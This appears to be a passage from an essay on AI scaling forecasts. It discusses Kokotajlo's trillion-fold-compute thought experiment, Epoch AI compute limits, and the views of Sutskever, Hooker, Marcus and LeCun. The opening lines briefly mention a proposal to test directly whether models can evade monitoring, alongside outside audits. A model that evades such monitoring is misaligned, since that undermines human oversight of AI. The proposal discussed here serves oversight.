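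He would rather combine several measures, including tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors working inside each company. He also suggests that developers wait before using a new model internally to build its successor. Pachocki concedes that loss doesn't capture progress from reasoning, and his proposal already allows for other measurements, so the two mainly disagree about how much weight to give loss. Google DeepMind researchers add, according to PYMNTS, that low loss doesn't prove a model is accurate. A model can predict nearly every token of a proof correctly and still get the crucial step wrong.

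### A trillion times more compute

Most forecasters start with a goal, such as AI that transforms the economy, and ask how much compute it will take. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo reversed the question. He imagined that the people of 2020 suddenly had 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more compute, a trillion times as much, but only the ideas of their own time. He then sketched five projects they could attempt:

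- **OmegaStar**, a giant game-playing system that learns by reinforcement learning across a huge range of games
- **Amp(GPT-7)**, an enormous language model combined with ordinary software, using an evolutionary search to find combinations that work well
- **Crystal Nights**, a simulation of evolution that might produce intelligent artificial life
- **Skunkworks**, an automated search through engineering designs, each tested in a detailed simulation
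- **Neuromorph**, a rough simulation of a scanned human brain, improved by repeated selection

Kokotajlo first put the chance that at least one such project would lead to transformative AI at 90%, then lowered it to 80% after discussing it with others. He gave about a 20% chance that scaling laws would break down at some point, though he thought several of the projects would still work if they did. He also allowed that long tasks might need far more training than short ones.

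One reviewer praised the question but objected that the examples describe inputs and not results. Skunkworks, for instance, says little more than that engineers would find extra compute useful for simulations. Amp(GPT-7) has the same problem. People in 2020 could have run a smaller version of its evolutionary search on GPT-3's budget, perhaps with 1,600 steps instead of 50,000. Kokotajlo doesn't explain what the additional steps would achieve, so readers can judge the example only by the size of its numbers. He agreed that he could have argued more for the results, but said he had mainly wanted to draw attention to an important disagreement.

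Another commenter used the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, to argue that compute may not be the obstacle. Simulating 100 worm brains for a day each, over 100 generations of selection, would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which cost around $3 at the time. Yet the commenter knew of no simulation as capable as a real worm. Kokotajlo replied that a worm's genes may specify each neuron individually, whereas a human brain has far too many neurons for that, so worms may be harder to simulate for their size. This is possible, but it is a biological question that more compute wouldn't settle.

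The thought experiment is more useful for spreading out probabilities than for predicting any one project. Suppose the 80% is divided evenly over the 12 orders of magnitude. Grok 4 used about 1,600 times GPT-3's compute, so developers have covered about 3.2 orders of magnitude. Another 2.6 would bring them to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the size of training run that Epoch AI considered feasible by 2030. If developers have not yet reached transformative AI, there is about a 22% chance that this increase would be enough. The even division is arbitrary, and someone who thinks the threshold is close to the compute of a human lifetime would put more of the probability on the early orders of magnitude.

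Training compute may never reach a trillion times GPT-3's, or about 3 × 10³⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI expects delays between chips to limit single training runs to somewhere between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP, which leaves seven or eight of the twelve orders of magnitude within reach of present methods. But developers won't be restricted to the ideas of 2020.

### The case for new ideas

In 2017, Ilya Sutskever credited 95% of progress to large, fast experiments, but by November 2025 he had changed his mind. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said the field was now returning to an "age of research", this time with big computers. He doubted that increasing scale 100 times would transform everything.

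His main reason is that models generalise much worse than people. He compares them to a student who practises for 10,000 hours to win programming contests. A second student who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well will probably have the better career, because talent carries over to other work more reliably than drilling does. More reinforcement learning on test-like problems gives models more of this drilling.

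The events of 2026 support about half of this view. OpenAI's loss fell faster than before, so pretraining was not exhausted. But OpenAI attributes part of that improvement to research, and Anthropic advanced the frontier with several models that each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of Grok 4's total. Neither company simply repeated an old method with 100 times the compute. Naam's workplace data also fit Sutskever's complaint that success on tests carries over poorly to ordinary work.

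Sara Hooker, who used to lead research at the AI company Cohere, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the link between compute and performance has become unreliable. She points to small models that beat much larger ones. For example, Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, outperformed Falcon 180B, which came out a year earlier and has more than 22 times as many parameters.

Some small models still take a lot of compute to train, however. By the usual formula, training Falcon 180B on about 3.5 trillion tokens took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Llama 3 8B therefore used about a fifth as much compute as Falcon 180B, but more than twice as much as GPT-3, because its developers used the compute to train on more text instead of adding parameters.

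Hooker's examples are still strong evidence that better data and methods can outweigh a fivefold difference in compute within a year. But the same improvements would also have improved a larger model, so the examples don't show that compute has stopped helping. Meta's 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 outperformed the small one. For the fourth premise, this means the largest training run won't necessarily produce the next surprise.

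Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued in 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall". He said that scaling laws describe how well models predict text, not how well they understand it, and that the laws might stop holding. He wanted researchers to combine neural networks with systems that manipulate symbols according to rules. Progress has continued since then. GPT-4 came out a year later, and by 2026 OpenAI's models were solving open mathematical problems. Marcus's distinction between prediction and ability has held up better, since Pachocki lists the gap between loss and useful tasks as a weakness of his own measure. Marcus can also point to some of the best recent systems, which write programs and check their answers with other software, although they still rely mainly on the neural network.

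Yann LeCun, who led the 1989 work on reading digits, believes that large language models will never reach human-level intelligence, however big they become. He compares their training data with what a child sees. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves deliver around 2 megabytes a second. That comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as the text used to train a leading language model, and the child has used it to learn how solid objects behave. LeCun wants systems that learn from video by predicting the important features of what happens next, rather than every pixel.

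Systems trained mainly to predict text have solved research problems in mathematics, which is more than LeCun's critics or supporters would once have expected. But mathematics, like programming and cybersecurity, where these systems have also improved, is the kind of material they handle best. OpenAI measured its loss on code, so its chart doesn't show how well a machine can see or use its hands. Moravec thought in the 1990s that sensing would need far more computing power than reasoning. If LeCun is right, learning from video will also need a great deal of computing power, but adding more to today's language models won't be enough.
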